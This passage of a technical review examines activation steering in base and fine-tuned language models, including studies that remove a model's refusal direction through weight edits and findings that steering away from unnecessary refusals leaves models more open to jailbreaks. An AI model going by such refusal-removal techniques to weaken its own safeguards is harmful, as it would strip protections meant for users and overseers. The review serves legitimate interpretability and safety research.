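where lms is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to the unrelated one, and ss is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype. Suppose lms is 80 and ss is 65, which gives a score of 56. If steering suppresses only unrelated continuations and lms rises to 90, the score becomes 63, although the preference for stereotypes hasn't changed. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) reported average improvements from steering of 12.8% on BBQ, another test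 of social bias, and 1% on StereoSet. Such averages don't show which outputs changed.

The pattern that Raedler and colleagues found could also arise without any change in geometry. Suppose steering lowers the logit of the stereotyped continuation by 1 and the logit of the unrelated one by 0.5. The table shows the effect of these same changes on two invented models. The tuned model starts with fewer stereotyped outputs.

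| Model | Stereotyped | Anti-stereotyped | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, unsteered | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Pretrained, steered | 30.4% | 49.6% | 20.0% |
| Tuned, unsteered | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Tuned, steered | 4.5% | 73.3% | 22.2% |

In the pretrained model, steering cuts stereotyped outputs by about 20 points and leaves unrelated outputs unchanged. In the fine-tuned model, it cuts stereotyped outputs by 5.5 points and unrelated outputs by 7.8. The vector has the same effect on the scores before the softmax in both models. Comparing those scores instead of the outputs would avoid the mistaken conclusion that steering had become less precise.

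### Weaker steering and less specific steering

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) distinguishes specificity from efficacy, which is whether an intervention changes the target property at all. Fine-tuning could reduce either one. With linear readouts $w_t$ for the target and $w_s$ for some other property, a vector $v$ of strength $\alpha$ changes them by $\alpha w_t^\top v$ and $\alpha w_s^\top v$. If fine-tuning halves both inner products, steering is weaker, and doubling $\alpha$ restores the original result. If the ratio

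$$\frac{|w_s^\top v|}{|w_t^\top v|}$$

rises, steering is less specific, and no choice of $\alpha$ repairs it. The hypothesis concerns this ratio. To test it, one should compare side effects at strengths that produce equal intended effects, which may mean different values of $\alpha$ in the two models.

Matching matters because the total disturbance can grow faster than the steering strength. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) steered a 1.5-billion-parameter base model and used KL divergence, a standard measure of how far a distribution has moved, to compare its next-token probabilities with and without steering.

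| Strength | KL divergence, steering vector | KL divergence, random vector of matched strength |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

The divergence grows with the square of the steering strength, so if the same nominal setting pushed a tuned model a third harder than its base model, we would expect about 78% more divergence even with no loss of specificity. The random vectors produced more than half as much divergence as the steering vector, so much of the disturbance may come from pushing the hidden states in any direction. KL divergence also includes the intended change, so it can't measure specificity alone. At strength 20, accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 42.3% to 40.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, and the random vector lowered it by about as much.

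### Instruction-tuned models that barely respond

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison of base and tuned models. It covers the base and instruction-tuned versions of SmolLM3-3B and of Qwen3 with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. One task was to make the models write about 60 concepts, such as carrots, doctors or golf, in response to unrelated prompts such as "Describe a place". The other was to make replies to provocative prompts less toxic.

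They tested three steering methods:

- Inference-time intervention (ITI) trains a classifier to tell apart hidden states with and without the concept, then pushes the last token's state along the classifier's direction.
- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds a difference of means to each generated token.
- Linear AcT fits a linear map that moves the distribution of hidden states without the concept onto the distribution with it.

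For each concept, the methods learned from 400 sentences about it and a sample of sentences about the other concepts. The models then wrote 1,000 continuations of up to 100 tokens. A larger model, OLMo2-32B, rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the prompt. Its concept ratings matched human ratings in 992 of 1,188 cases.

In the base models, the methods that succeeded in introducing the concept also badly damaged the output. Linear AcT made SmolLM3 repeat "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot". In the instruction-tuned models, all three methods scored barely higher than no steering, and most continuations were indistinguishable from unsteered ones. Steering still reduced toxicity in the tuned models, and the tuned and base models differed less on this task. Prompting and a small amount of supervised fine-tuning did introduce the concepts,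 so the tuned models were able to write about them.

These results show a loss of efficacy but not of specificity, since the tuned models stayed fluent and kept following their prompts. If anything, the side effects that the hypothesis predicts for tuned models appeared in the base models. But steering barely changed the tuned models' output, so few side effects would be expected, and the experiment can't show how specific steering would be at a strength that worked. Macocco and colleagues report one result per method and model instead of a curve over strengths. They describe the tuned models as resilient to steering but don't test why. Steering also became less effective as the Qwen models got larger, which they suggest could reflect stronger biases in larger models.

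The chat format may have contributed to the weaker steering in the tuned models. Macocco and colleagues placed each training sentence in a template as the assistant's answer to "Tell me something." These models attend only to earlier tokens, so the tokens before the answer have the same hidden states whatever the answer is. Linear AcT averages over tokens. If the average includes the template and the template supplies half the tokens, the difference between the two classes shrinks by half. ITI and CAA use only the last token. If that token is the marker that closes the answer, the vector comes from a finished answer but is applied to one still in progress. Both problems would affect only the tuned models. Computing the vectors from the words of the answer alone would test this explanation.

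Confident predictions could have the same effect. The models sampled only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 60%. Suppose steering raises the score of the word "carrot" by 2. If the base model gave that word a probability of 20%, steering raises it to 65%, and "carrot" becomes the only word the model can sample. If a tuned model gives 95% to some other word and 1% to "carrot", the same steering raises "carrot" only to 7%, and the model still never samples it. Recording the probability of the concept's words, as well as judging the sampled text, would show whether this happened.

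Post-training seems to affect other steering methods too. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) trained a steering adapter on pairs of prompts that contain the word "honest" or "dishonest" and tested it on moral dilemmas. Across seven OLMo-3 models, steerability correlated with the stage of post-training, though Clark leaves a systematic study to future work. Scores typically have a standard deviation of 5 to 7 across training runs, which makes single models hard to compare. The adapter learns rotations within the model's weight matrices, so its results may not carry over to steering with a fixed vector.

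Four pairs from two families are a small sample. *Steering off Course* tested three other editing methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially from model to model.

### Emotion vectors in four pairs of small models

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, found much smaller differences between base and tuned versions. Each emotion vector is a difference of means between emotional and neutral text, scaled to unit length. Jeong added it at every layer with a strength proportional to the length of the hidden state:

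$$h \;\mapsto\; h + s\,\|h\|\,v$$

The main measure is the resulting shift of the hidden state along $v$. The table gives the ratio of each instruct model's shift to its base model's for five steering targets (calm, hostile, happy, desperate and the opposite of calm). It also gives the ratio of the text's perplexity at strength 0.05 to its perplexity at 0.005, and the cosine between hidden states on unrelated factual sentences.

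| Model | Shift, instruct ÷ base: mean (range) | Perplexity ratio, base | Perplexity ratio, instruct | Random-text cosine, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.33 (1.1–1.5) | 125 | 44 | 0.686 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.01 (1.0–1.04) | 12 | 24 | 0.845 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.21 (1.0–1.4) | 0.2 | 0.9 | not reported |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.96 (0.6–2.0) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.988 |

Fine-tuning changed the average shift in hidden states by at most a third, although individual emotions varied more in Gemma-3. Differences between model families were far larger. Steering towards happiness moved the hidden states by 16 in base Llama and by 7,591 in base Gemma-3. In the three families with both measurements, shifts were larger where random texts had higher cosine similarity, and Jeong concludes that anisotropy explains much of the variation.

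The arithmetic suggests a simpler explanation, that the shift mostly measures the length of the hidden states. Because $v$ has unit length, adding $s\|h\|v$ at one layer moves the hidden state along $v$ by exactly $s\|h\|$, whatever the shape of the cloud. A long common offset raises both this length and the cosine, so we should expect some correlation. But in a simple cloud of an offset plus even noise, raising the cosine from 0.686 to 0.988 without changing the noise makes the hidden states only about five times longer, while the shifts in the instruct version of Gemma-3 were on average 128 times those in Llama's instruct version. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as a larger overall scale, which doesn't affect the cosine.

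Jeong measured the random-text cosine only in tuned models, so we can't tell whether tuning raised it. The size of the shift also doesn't predict the effect on the text. Llama's hidden states moved least, but its text became the most incoherent, as measured by perplexity. An independent emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 scenarios, but Jeong doesn't give separate rates for base and instruct models.

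Tuning also had no consistent effect on how much steering damaged the text. Judged by the perplexity ratio, steering damaged Llama's instruct version less than its base version, but Qwen's instruct version more than its base. Both Qwen models had a perplexity of 958.8 at the higher strength, so their ratios differ only because of the lower strength. Perplexity is also a poor measure of damage because repetitive text is easy to predict. Macocco and colleagues found a rank correlation of zero between perplexity and judged fluency across their experiments, while the share of distinct words in the text had a correlation of 0.81 with fluency. This casts doubt on Jeong's classification of Gemma-2's base model as coherent under strong steering, since its perplexity fell from 29.8 to 5.0, which may mean the text became repetitive.

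Jeong's measurements on identical written passages show no trend towards greater similarity between the vectors for different emotions after tuning. From the base model to the instruct version, the average cosine between emotion vectors fell from 0.668 to 0.596 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.630 to 0.606 in Llama-3.1-8B, and barely changed in Mistral-7B (0.597 to 0.601). We might expect the vectors to become more alike if tuning entangled behaviours, so this is evidence against that hypothesis, but it is weak. Cosines between steering vectors don't measure interference, and they also depend on the neutral mean that is subtracted to compute every vector. If the means for the emotions and for neutral text were all equally far apart, every pair of vectors would have a cosine of 0.5.

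### Vectors that transfer from tuned models to base models

In one case, steering vectors from fine-tuned models worked in their base models, which suggests that fine-tuning had not degraded them. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) computed vectors for formatting instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lowercase. Each vector was the difference in mean activations between the same requests with and without the instruction. Vectors from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B made the base versions follow the instructions more often. In the 2B model, they worked better than the base model's own vectors, whether or not the prompt stated the instruction.

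A base model follows instructions less reliably, so its hidden states may contain a weaker trace of them, and a difference of means would then contain relatively more noise. The encoder trained on user intents in the earlier experiments behaved similarly, since tuning improved estimates for concepts related to the training. Stronger steering is another possible reason. With $u$ as the unit steering direction and $\bar z$ as the average of $h^\top u$ on prompts that contain the instruction, the method of Stolfo and colleagues replaces $h$ by

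$$h + (\bar z - h^\top u)\,u$$

so that every token ends up with the component $\bar z$ along $u$. If $\bar z$ also came from the instruct model and was larger there, the base model received a stronger push as well as a different direction.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found less complete transfer with vectors that were trained to improve mathematical reasoning rather than computed as differences of means. In three model families, vectors trained on the instruct version gave the base model between 28% and 38% of the improvement that its own vectors gave. In two of the families, vectors from a version specialised in mathematics gave 32% and 74%. Training fits a vector to the layers of one model, which could explain why these vectors lost more of their effect in transfer.

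Both results suggest that base and tuned models share at least part of the relevant directions. But both results cover only how well the vectors steer. A vector from a tuned model could transfer well and still have more side effects than the base model's own vector.

### Behaviour that returns while the edit remains

Fine-tuning can also follow an edit. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built edits into the weights of five instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained the models further. One edit removed the refusal direction $d$ from the matrices that write to the residual stream, completely in the three Llama models and partially in the other two. The second edit strengthened a direction for brief answers:

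$$W' = W + a\,dd^\top W$$

They then trained all the weights using either SFT or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The SFT data was OpenOrca, a collection of questions and answers in which about 0.1% of the answers are refusals. RLHF rewards answers according to a model trained on human preferences. The table gives averages over the five models. The last row for each behaviour shows how much of the weights' original strength along $d$ had returned.

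| Measure | Before edit | After edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| Refusal direction: strength recovered | – | – | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Answer length in tokens, with a request for brevity | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |
| Brevity direction: strength recovered | – | – | 0.04% | 0.01% |

By Glass and colleagues' measure, SFT reversed 69% of the edit's effect on refusals on average. But unedited models given the same SFT refused 94% of the requests, 33 percentage points more than the edited models. By that comparison, about 39% of the original effect survived. Results varied widely between models. After SFT, the edited models' refusal rates ranged from 45% in Llama-3-8B to 86% in Qwen3-14B, and SOLAR's answers returned to their original length.

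SFT and RLHF used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF preserves edits better than SFT. SFT trained the models on written refusals, while RLHF could discourage harmful answers only through the reward. Glass and colleagues conclude that an edit loses its effect when the training data work against it. The refusal results fit this conclusion, but Glass and colleagues didn't vary the share of refusals in the data, which would test it directly.

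Training reversed at most 0.79% of any weight edit, and across the 20 runs, how much the weights recovered did not correlate significantly with how much the behaviour recovered. Glass and colleagues infer that the models developed another way to refuse. But the percentage was likely to be low anyway, because the Llama edits remove everything a matrix writes along $d$, while fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly.

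Training could also have rebuilt part of the refusal signal along the same direction. The row vector $r = d^\top W$ determines how strongly the original matrix writes along $d$ for a given input. Suppose the inputs on harmful requests all point along a vector $m$ whose cosine with $r$ is $c$. A new row along $m$ with length $c\|r\|$ restores the whole signal for those requests. By Glass and colleagues' measure, this new row reverses only $c^2$ of the edit, or 1% if $c = 0.1$. The strength along $d$ would then recover by 10%, well above the 2% maximum they observed, so this mechanism may explain only part of the result unless $c$ is very small. They did find that training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along $d$ as along random directions. Removing $d$ again after SFT would show whether the new refusals still depend on it, but they leave that test for future work.

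*Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how training could offset an edit without changing the edited matrix. To first order, adding a suitable shift to a feed-forward network's output has the same effect as a small update to its weights. Training can therefore change a later layer so that it cancels most of the edit's effect on the output.

If a vector from the base model stops working after fine-tuning, later layers may be responding to it differently even though the geometry at the edited layer hasn't changed. Glass and colleagues showed experimentally that ordinary training can change how much an edit affects behaviour, but they didn't measure anisotropy or test whether the edits had more side effects after training.

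### Longer hidden states, compensation and shared directions

Longer hidden states are probably not the main reason steering fails in tuned models. If fine-tuning lengthened the hidden states, a vector of fixed length would have less effect after normalization, so steering would be weak and have few side effects, as Macocco and colleagues found. But Linear AcT also failed, and it acts at the normalization layers, where differences in length largely disappear. Jeong's shifts, read as rough measurements of length, also suggest that tuning lengthens hidden states by no more than about a third on average. That would reduce the relative size of a fixed vector by at most about a quarter, too little to explain an almost complete failure. The two studies used different models, so measuring the lengths in the Qwen3 and SmolLM3 pairs would be a better test.

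Later layers might also counteract steering during generation. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five instruction-tuned models towards topics unrelated to the question. In 3.8% of its answers, Llama-3.3-70B broke off with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and then gave a better answer, even though the steering continued. The four smaller models did this in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained such a restart.

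Off-topic words already in the text make a correction more likely, which explains part of this recovery. To test whether the preceding words explain all of it, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text after a natural correction with a continuation of an equally long on-topic passage, both under steering. Relative to a baseline without such a passage, the text after the correction improved 2.1 times as much as the continuation, so the preceding words don't explain all of the recovery. Setting 26 internal features associated with self-correction to zero reduced the number of restarts by 25%.

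The experiment included no base models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning causes the resistance. Further training of Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction made restarts more frequent but no more successful. Explicit restarts are also too rare to explain why most steered answers in Macocco and colleagues' tuned models looked like unsteered ones. Silent compensation could be more common, but this measure doesn't detect it.

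McKenzie and colleagues also show that the right steering strength can vary by topic within one model. When they set the strength separately for each topic, 7.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's answers contained a restart. With one strength for all topics, the figure never exceeded 2.7%, because the same setting turned some answers into gibberish and barely affected others. Comparing a base and a tuned model at one shared strength could mislead in the same way, because different concepts might be over-steered in each model.

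Compensation and anisotropy predict different side effects. If later layers cancel any push, both its intended and unintended effects should shrink. If fine-tuning entangles behaviours, the unintended effects should grow relative to the intended one, as in Raedler and colleagues' results. But entanglement doesn't require a more anisotropic space. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) attributes unintended effects to subspaces shared by several behaviours. Fine-tuning could make two behaviours depend on the same few directions while barely changing the offset and effective rank of the whole cloud. For example, a model trained to be cautious about both stereotypes and medical questions might use one direction for both, so steering against bias would also change its medical answers. The inner products between the steering vector and the readouts would reveal this overlap,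 but measures of the whole cloud could miss it.

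## Which geometric properties predict steering success and side effects

Few studies compare steering in a base model and its fine-tuned version, but several steer one model towards many behaviours. Steering works far better for some behaviours than for others, and researchers have looked for geometric properties that predict which ones. If such properties exist, they might also explain why fine-tuning changes how a model responds to steering.

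### Directional agreement and separation

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring immediate rewards or holding liberal political views. Each dataset contains questions with one answer that matches the behaviour and one that doesn't. Braun filled in each answer and recorded the activations at layer 13, $h_i^+$ for the matching answer and $h_i^-$ for the other. As Panickssery and colleagues did, Braun then averaged the differences $\Delta_i = h_i^+ - h_i^-$, here over 250 questions, to get the steering vector $v$.

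Directional agreement is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(\Delta_i, v)$$

It equals 1 if all pairs differ in the same direction and approaches 0 if the directions scatter. To measure separation, Braun projected the hidden states onto the line through the two class means and computed

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{(s_+^2 + s_-^2)/2}}$$

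where $m_\pm$ and $s_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the projected hidden states in the two classes. A $d'$ of 2 means that the class means lie two standard deviations apart.

Braun then added $v$ while the model answered 500 new questions, and measured how much this raised the score of the matching answer relative to the other one. For about a third of the questions, steering lowered this relative score instead. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

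*Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that across the 36 behaviours, directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average effect and −0.78 with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. Agreement averaged 0.48 in the six most steerable datasets and 0.19 in the six least steerable. It had a correlation of 0.71 with $d'$, which also correlated significantly with both outcomes.

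Part of the link between agreement and effect size comes from the length of the steering vector. If all the differences have about the same length $L$, the agreement equals $\|v\|/L$, so an agreement of 0.48 instead of 0.19 means a steering vector about 2.5 times as long. Braun added each vector at its full length, so behaviours with high agreement were also steered more strongly. But the average effect was about nine times larger in the most steerable group than in the least steerable (2.74 against 0.29), which the difference in length doesn't explain. To a first approximation, vector length doesn't affect which way an answer moves, so the correlation of −0.78 is better evidence than effect size.

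### What low agreement reflects

Low agreement mostly reflects real variation from question to question. The vector can still be estimated well, so estimation error is unlikely to explain poor steering when agreement is low. With an agreement of 0.19 and differences of similar length, the total variance of the differences is about 27 times the squared length of $v$. Averaging 250 pairs divides this by 250, which leaves an error of about 11% of the squared length. The estimate would then have a cosine of about 0.95 with the vector from an unlimited number of pairs. In Braun's own test, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs for most datasets.

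Some of that variation comes from the format, because many of the questions have the letters A and B as answers. Balancing the letters, as in the Llama 2 experiments described earlier, removes their effect from the average but not from the individual differences, so they still lower the agreement. For example, if the behaviour contributes the same vector $v$ to every pair, and the letters add $b$ to half of the differences and $-b$ to the others, the agreement is only 0.45 when $b$ is perpendicular to $v$ and twice as long.

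Braun also changed the prompts while keeping the behaviours the same. One variant put an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour before each question and did not fill in an answer. The differences then agreed much more closely, and for most datasets a vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector. Steering hardly benefited, however, as the average effect fell from 1.30 to 0.91 and the share of questions that moved the wrong way fell from 33% to 29%. The test questions kept the original format, which may have favoured the original vectors. Still, this experiment comes closest among these studies to testing agreement itself, and it suggests that high agreement is more a sign that a behaviour is easy to steer than a cause of it.

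Braun repeated the separation test along the directions found by linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression. The two classes barely overlapped along these directions, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This doesn't show that the model represents every behaviour clearly, because Braun fitted the classifiers to 1,000 hidden states in 4,096 dimensions and evaluated them on the same states. A linear classifier can almost always separate that few points in that many dimensions, even with random labels.

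### Signal-to-noise ratio across models and layers

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested whether such links hold more widely. They used six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety, and treated each combination of dataset and layer as one observation. Their measure of success, steerability, is the slope of the answer scores as the steering strength increases. The best predictor was the signal-to-noise ratio

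$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_+ + \mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma_-}$$

where $\Sigma_+$ and $\Sigma_-$ are the covariances within the two classes. They also tried directional agreement, manifold capacity (which is higher when fewer random dimensions are enough to separate the classes) and intrinsic dimension (an estimate of how many dimensions the paired differences occupy). The table gives Pearson correlations with steerability.

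| Measure | Range over the six models | All models, controlling for dataset | All models, controlling for layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

Of these measures, intrinsic dimension comes closest to counting the directions in use, and it was the weakest predictor. It correlated negatively with steerability for the persona datasets and positively for truthfulness and safety. This gives little support to the idea that steering works better when representations use more dimensions, although the measure covers only the paired differences, not the full hidden states.

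Vector length also inflates these correlations, because doubling $v$ without changing the spread roughly doubles the slope and quadruples the SNR. But length isn't the whole explanation. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested the SNR's numerator and denominator separately on the persona datasets, and in five of the six models the full ratio generally predicted steerability better than either part.

To find out why the ratio works, they generated artificial hidden states with a known feature direction and computed steering vectors from 400 pairs. The SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the steering vector and the true direction. They take this as evidence that the SNR predicts success because it detects how well the vector recovers the feature. But the result follows almost entirely from the set-up. If the noise in the two classes is independent, the cosine $\pi$ satisfies approximately

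$$\pi^2 \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n\,\text{SNR}}$$

With $n$ fixed, a higher SNR necessarily means a higher cosine. Sampling error causes nearly all of the difference between the vector and the true direction in this simulation, but it was already small in Braun's data. The simulation therefore doesn't explain why some behaviours in real models are hard to steer even with an accurately estimated vector.

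### The cost of finding a good layer and strength

Poor results at a fixed layer and strength could also mean that those settings were wrong. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful vector often exists but takes many trials to find. They steered three instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, towards 20 concepts such as apathy or describing everything as cooking. An optimiser had 50 trials to find the best layer and strength, and a language model judged the resulting free text.

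For each layer, they computed the average cosine between pairs of differences, taken at the last token of the prompt. This is the random-pair cosine from the background section, applied to differences instead of hidden states, and it roughly equals the square of directional agreement. Restricting the search to the 15 layers with the highest values cut the number of trials needed to reach 95% of a run's best score from 13.7 to 8.2. A smaller search space tends to speed up any search, but the best score also changed by only 0.16 points out of 100 on average, so the chosen layers evidently included good ones. The restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues likewise report in *Predictable Steering* that $d'$ reliably identifies the best layer.

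Robertson and colleagues also separated two kinds of disagreement. They had five pairs of prompts for each concept and applied each pair to 100 questions. Disagreement between prompt pairs on the same question points to a flaw in the prompts, which better wording could fix. If the pairs agree on each question but the shared direction changes from one question to the next, no single vector can fit all the questions. They call the ratio

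$$\frac{\text{average cosine within a question}}{\text{average cosine over all pairs of differences}}$$

the granularity of a concept. It is close to 1 when the direction is stable across questions. Higher granularity went with a lower best score (a correlation of −0.46) and with more trials (0.44, or 0.37 by rank). These links are clearly weaker than the ones for multiple-choice answers, but they hold after a search over layers and strengths, so they can't come only from a bad default setting.

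### A study that found no link

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 towards 50 behaviours, including double spacing, power-seeking and imitating Marie Curie. They computed each vector from 200 examples, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100 for the trait. Vector separation didn't predict the average trait score (Pearson correlation −0.045, rank correlation −0.122). With 50 behaviours, the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which rules out a link anywhere near as strong as Braun's.

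| Study | Measure of the examples | Models | Measure of success | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Directional agreement | One chat model, one layer | Shift in answer scores | 0.76 |
| Bhattarai and Alhanai | Signal-to-noise ratio | Six instruct models, many layers | Slope of answer scores | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Granularity (low is better) | Three instruct models, layer chosen by search | Best score for free text | −0.46 |
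| Bas and Novak | Difference between examples, not divided by spread | One model, one layer | Average trait score of free text | −0.045 |

The results conflict less than the headline correlations suggest, because Bas and Novak measured a different property. They describe separation both as the difference between the mean activations of the positive and negative examples and as the difference between those examples' trait scores. Neither version accounts for how much the examples vary, whereas directional agreement, $d'$ and the SNR all do.

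Noise can also increase the raw difference in activations, because estimation error makes a vector longer as well as less accurate. Consistent with this, Bas and Novak found that as they added examples, the difference shrank and steering improved.

They also measured success differently, using the trait score after steering rather than the change that steering caused. By that measure, a trait that rises from 85 to 90 counts as a greater success than one that rises from 5 to 60. This matters because their list includes both agreeableness, which a chat model may show without steering, and pirates. Trait scores also rose with steering strength up to a point and then fell, so if an average includes strengths beyond the peak, a longer vector could lower it by passing the peak at a lower strength setting. In the multiple-choice studies, a longer vector mostly raised the measured effect.

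The study shows that the length of a steering vector poorly predicts results in free text. It is still unknown whether directional agreement would have predicted the same 50 scores, but Robertson and colleagues' moderate correlations are probably the best indication of what to expect.

### Why these measures differ from anisotropy

Directional agreement, $d'$ and the SNR describe the examples used to build one steering vector. Anisotropy describes all the hidden states at a layer, and it can change while the other three measures stay the same.

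This illustration uses a layer with 100 dimensions and no common offset. The two hidden states in each pair of examples share a part that comes from the question, with variance 1 on every axis, and each has its own noise, with variance 0.06 on every axis. The behaviour adds a difference of length 2 along the first axis, and there are enough pairs to estimate it accurately. The table shows how four separate changes affect each measure. The random-pair cosine and effective rank describe ordinary text, whose hidden states have the same offset and covariance as one class of examples.

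| Change | Random-pair cosine | Effective rank | Directional agreement | $d'$ | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.019 |
| Add an offset of length 31 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.019 |
| Raise the question variance on the second axis to 1,000 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.50 | 1.94 | 0.0018 |
| Turn half of the question variance into separate noise | 0 | 100 | 0.19 | 1.94 | 0.019 |
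| Halve the difference between the classes | 0 | 100 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.0047 |

The offset produces severe anisotropy by the cosine measure but does not change the last three columns. The dominant axis cuts the effective rank from 100 to 2.1, but agreement and $d'$ stay the same because the extra variance cancels within pairs and is perpendicular to the steering vector. The last two changes reduce agreement without changing the distribution of ordinary hidden states.

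The SNR falls when one axis becomes dominant because its denominator is the total variance. It would fall by the same amount if the extra variance were spread evenly over all 100 axes, which would leave the effective rank at 100. Even a strong link between SNR and steerability is therefore not evidence about whether unevenness affects steerability. Jorgensen and colleagues tested this more directly by comparing anisotropy with steering layer by layer, and found no link between the two.

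In real models the measures may still be correlated. If variance along a dominant axis doesn't cancel within pairs, or if the steering vector points partly along that axis, greater unevenness will lower the agreement or $d'$. How often this happens depends on the behaviour and how well the researcher matched the prompts.

### Whether geometry predicts side effects

All of these correlations concern the intended effect. Bhattarai and Alhanai note that stronger separation might improve steerability while making the text less fluent. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering lowered the average relevance of the answers to 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. But they correlated vector separation only with the trait score, so their analysis doesn't link this side effect to geometry.

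Agreement may not predict side effects, because pairs that differ consistently can still differ in more than one property. Suppose that in every pair of examples the honest answer is also longer than the dishonest one, by the same amount. The differences then agree perfectly, but the vector changes the answer's length along with its honesty.

The most careful framework for side effects comes from Goyal and Daumé. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, they divide specificity into three parts:

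- General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, survive.
- Control specificity means that closely related behaviour survives. A model steered to stop refusing harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
- Robust specificity means that the related behaviour also survives unfamiliar or adversarial inputs, such as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

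Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks reviewed, eight had some test of fluency or general performance, two had at least a partial test of related behaviour, and none tested robustness.

Goyal and Daumé applied five steering methods to instruction-tuned models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering reduced unnecessary refusals and largely preserved both general ability and the refusal of plainly harmful requests, but it made the models substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. In a second experiment, they steered models to rely on the supplied text over what they had learned in training. These models also did well on the ordinary checks but became easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

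The framework defines side effects as changes in behavioural scores after steering, so it doesn't show whether geometry causes them. One of the five methods makes the direction for unnecessary refusal orthogonal to the direction for justified refusal, then removes the unnecessary-refusal direction from the hidden states. Vulnerability to jailbreaks rose even when the methods explicitly protected justified refusals. Making two directions orthogonal doesn't guarantee that later layers process them separately.

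The jailbreak result may not require entanglement. Suppose the model refuses whenever a single refusal signal is above zero. The signal is 6 for an openly harmful request, 1.5 for the same request inside a jailbreak, and 1 for a harmless request that the model wrongly refuses. Steering that lowers every signal by 2 fixes the harmless case and leaves the open request at 4, which the model still refuses. But the jailbroken request drops to −0.5, and the model complies. The edit changed only one property, by the same amount for every input, and did damage because the jailbroken request was already close to the threshold. Neither the offset nor the effective rank measures that closeness.

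### From differences between behaviours to effects of training

Most of these correlations compare different behaviours in the same model. They may not predict how fine-tuning changes the steering of a single behaviour, because the two kinds of variation can have different causes. According to Braun, Tan and colleagues had earlier found that the behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama 2-7B-Chat were mostly also easy to steer in Qwen-14B-Chat. That suggests that the dataset matters a great deal, but it doesn't show that the model matters little. If steering were half as strong in one model as in the other for every behaviour, the correlation would still be perfect.

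Bhattarai and Alhanai's comparison within datasets comes closer, since it holds the behaviour fixed and varies the layer. The SNR still correlated with steerability (0.74, or 0.56 by rank). But an earlier layer has more layers after it, so varying the layer changes the later computation as well as the representation. Fine-tuning can also change both. If it changed only the layers after the one being steered, agreement and $d'$ would stay the same while steering became weaker or less specific.

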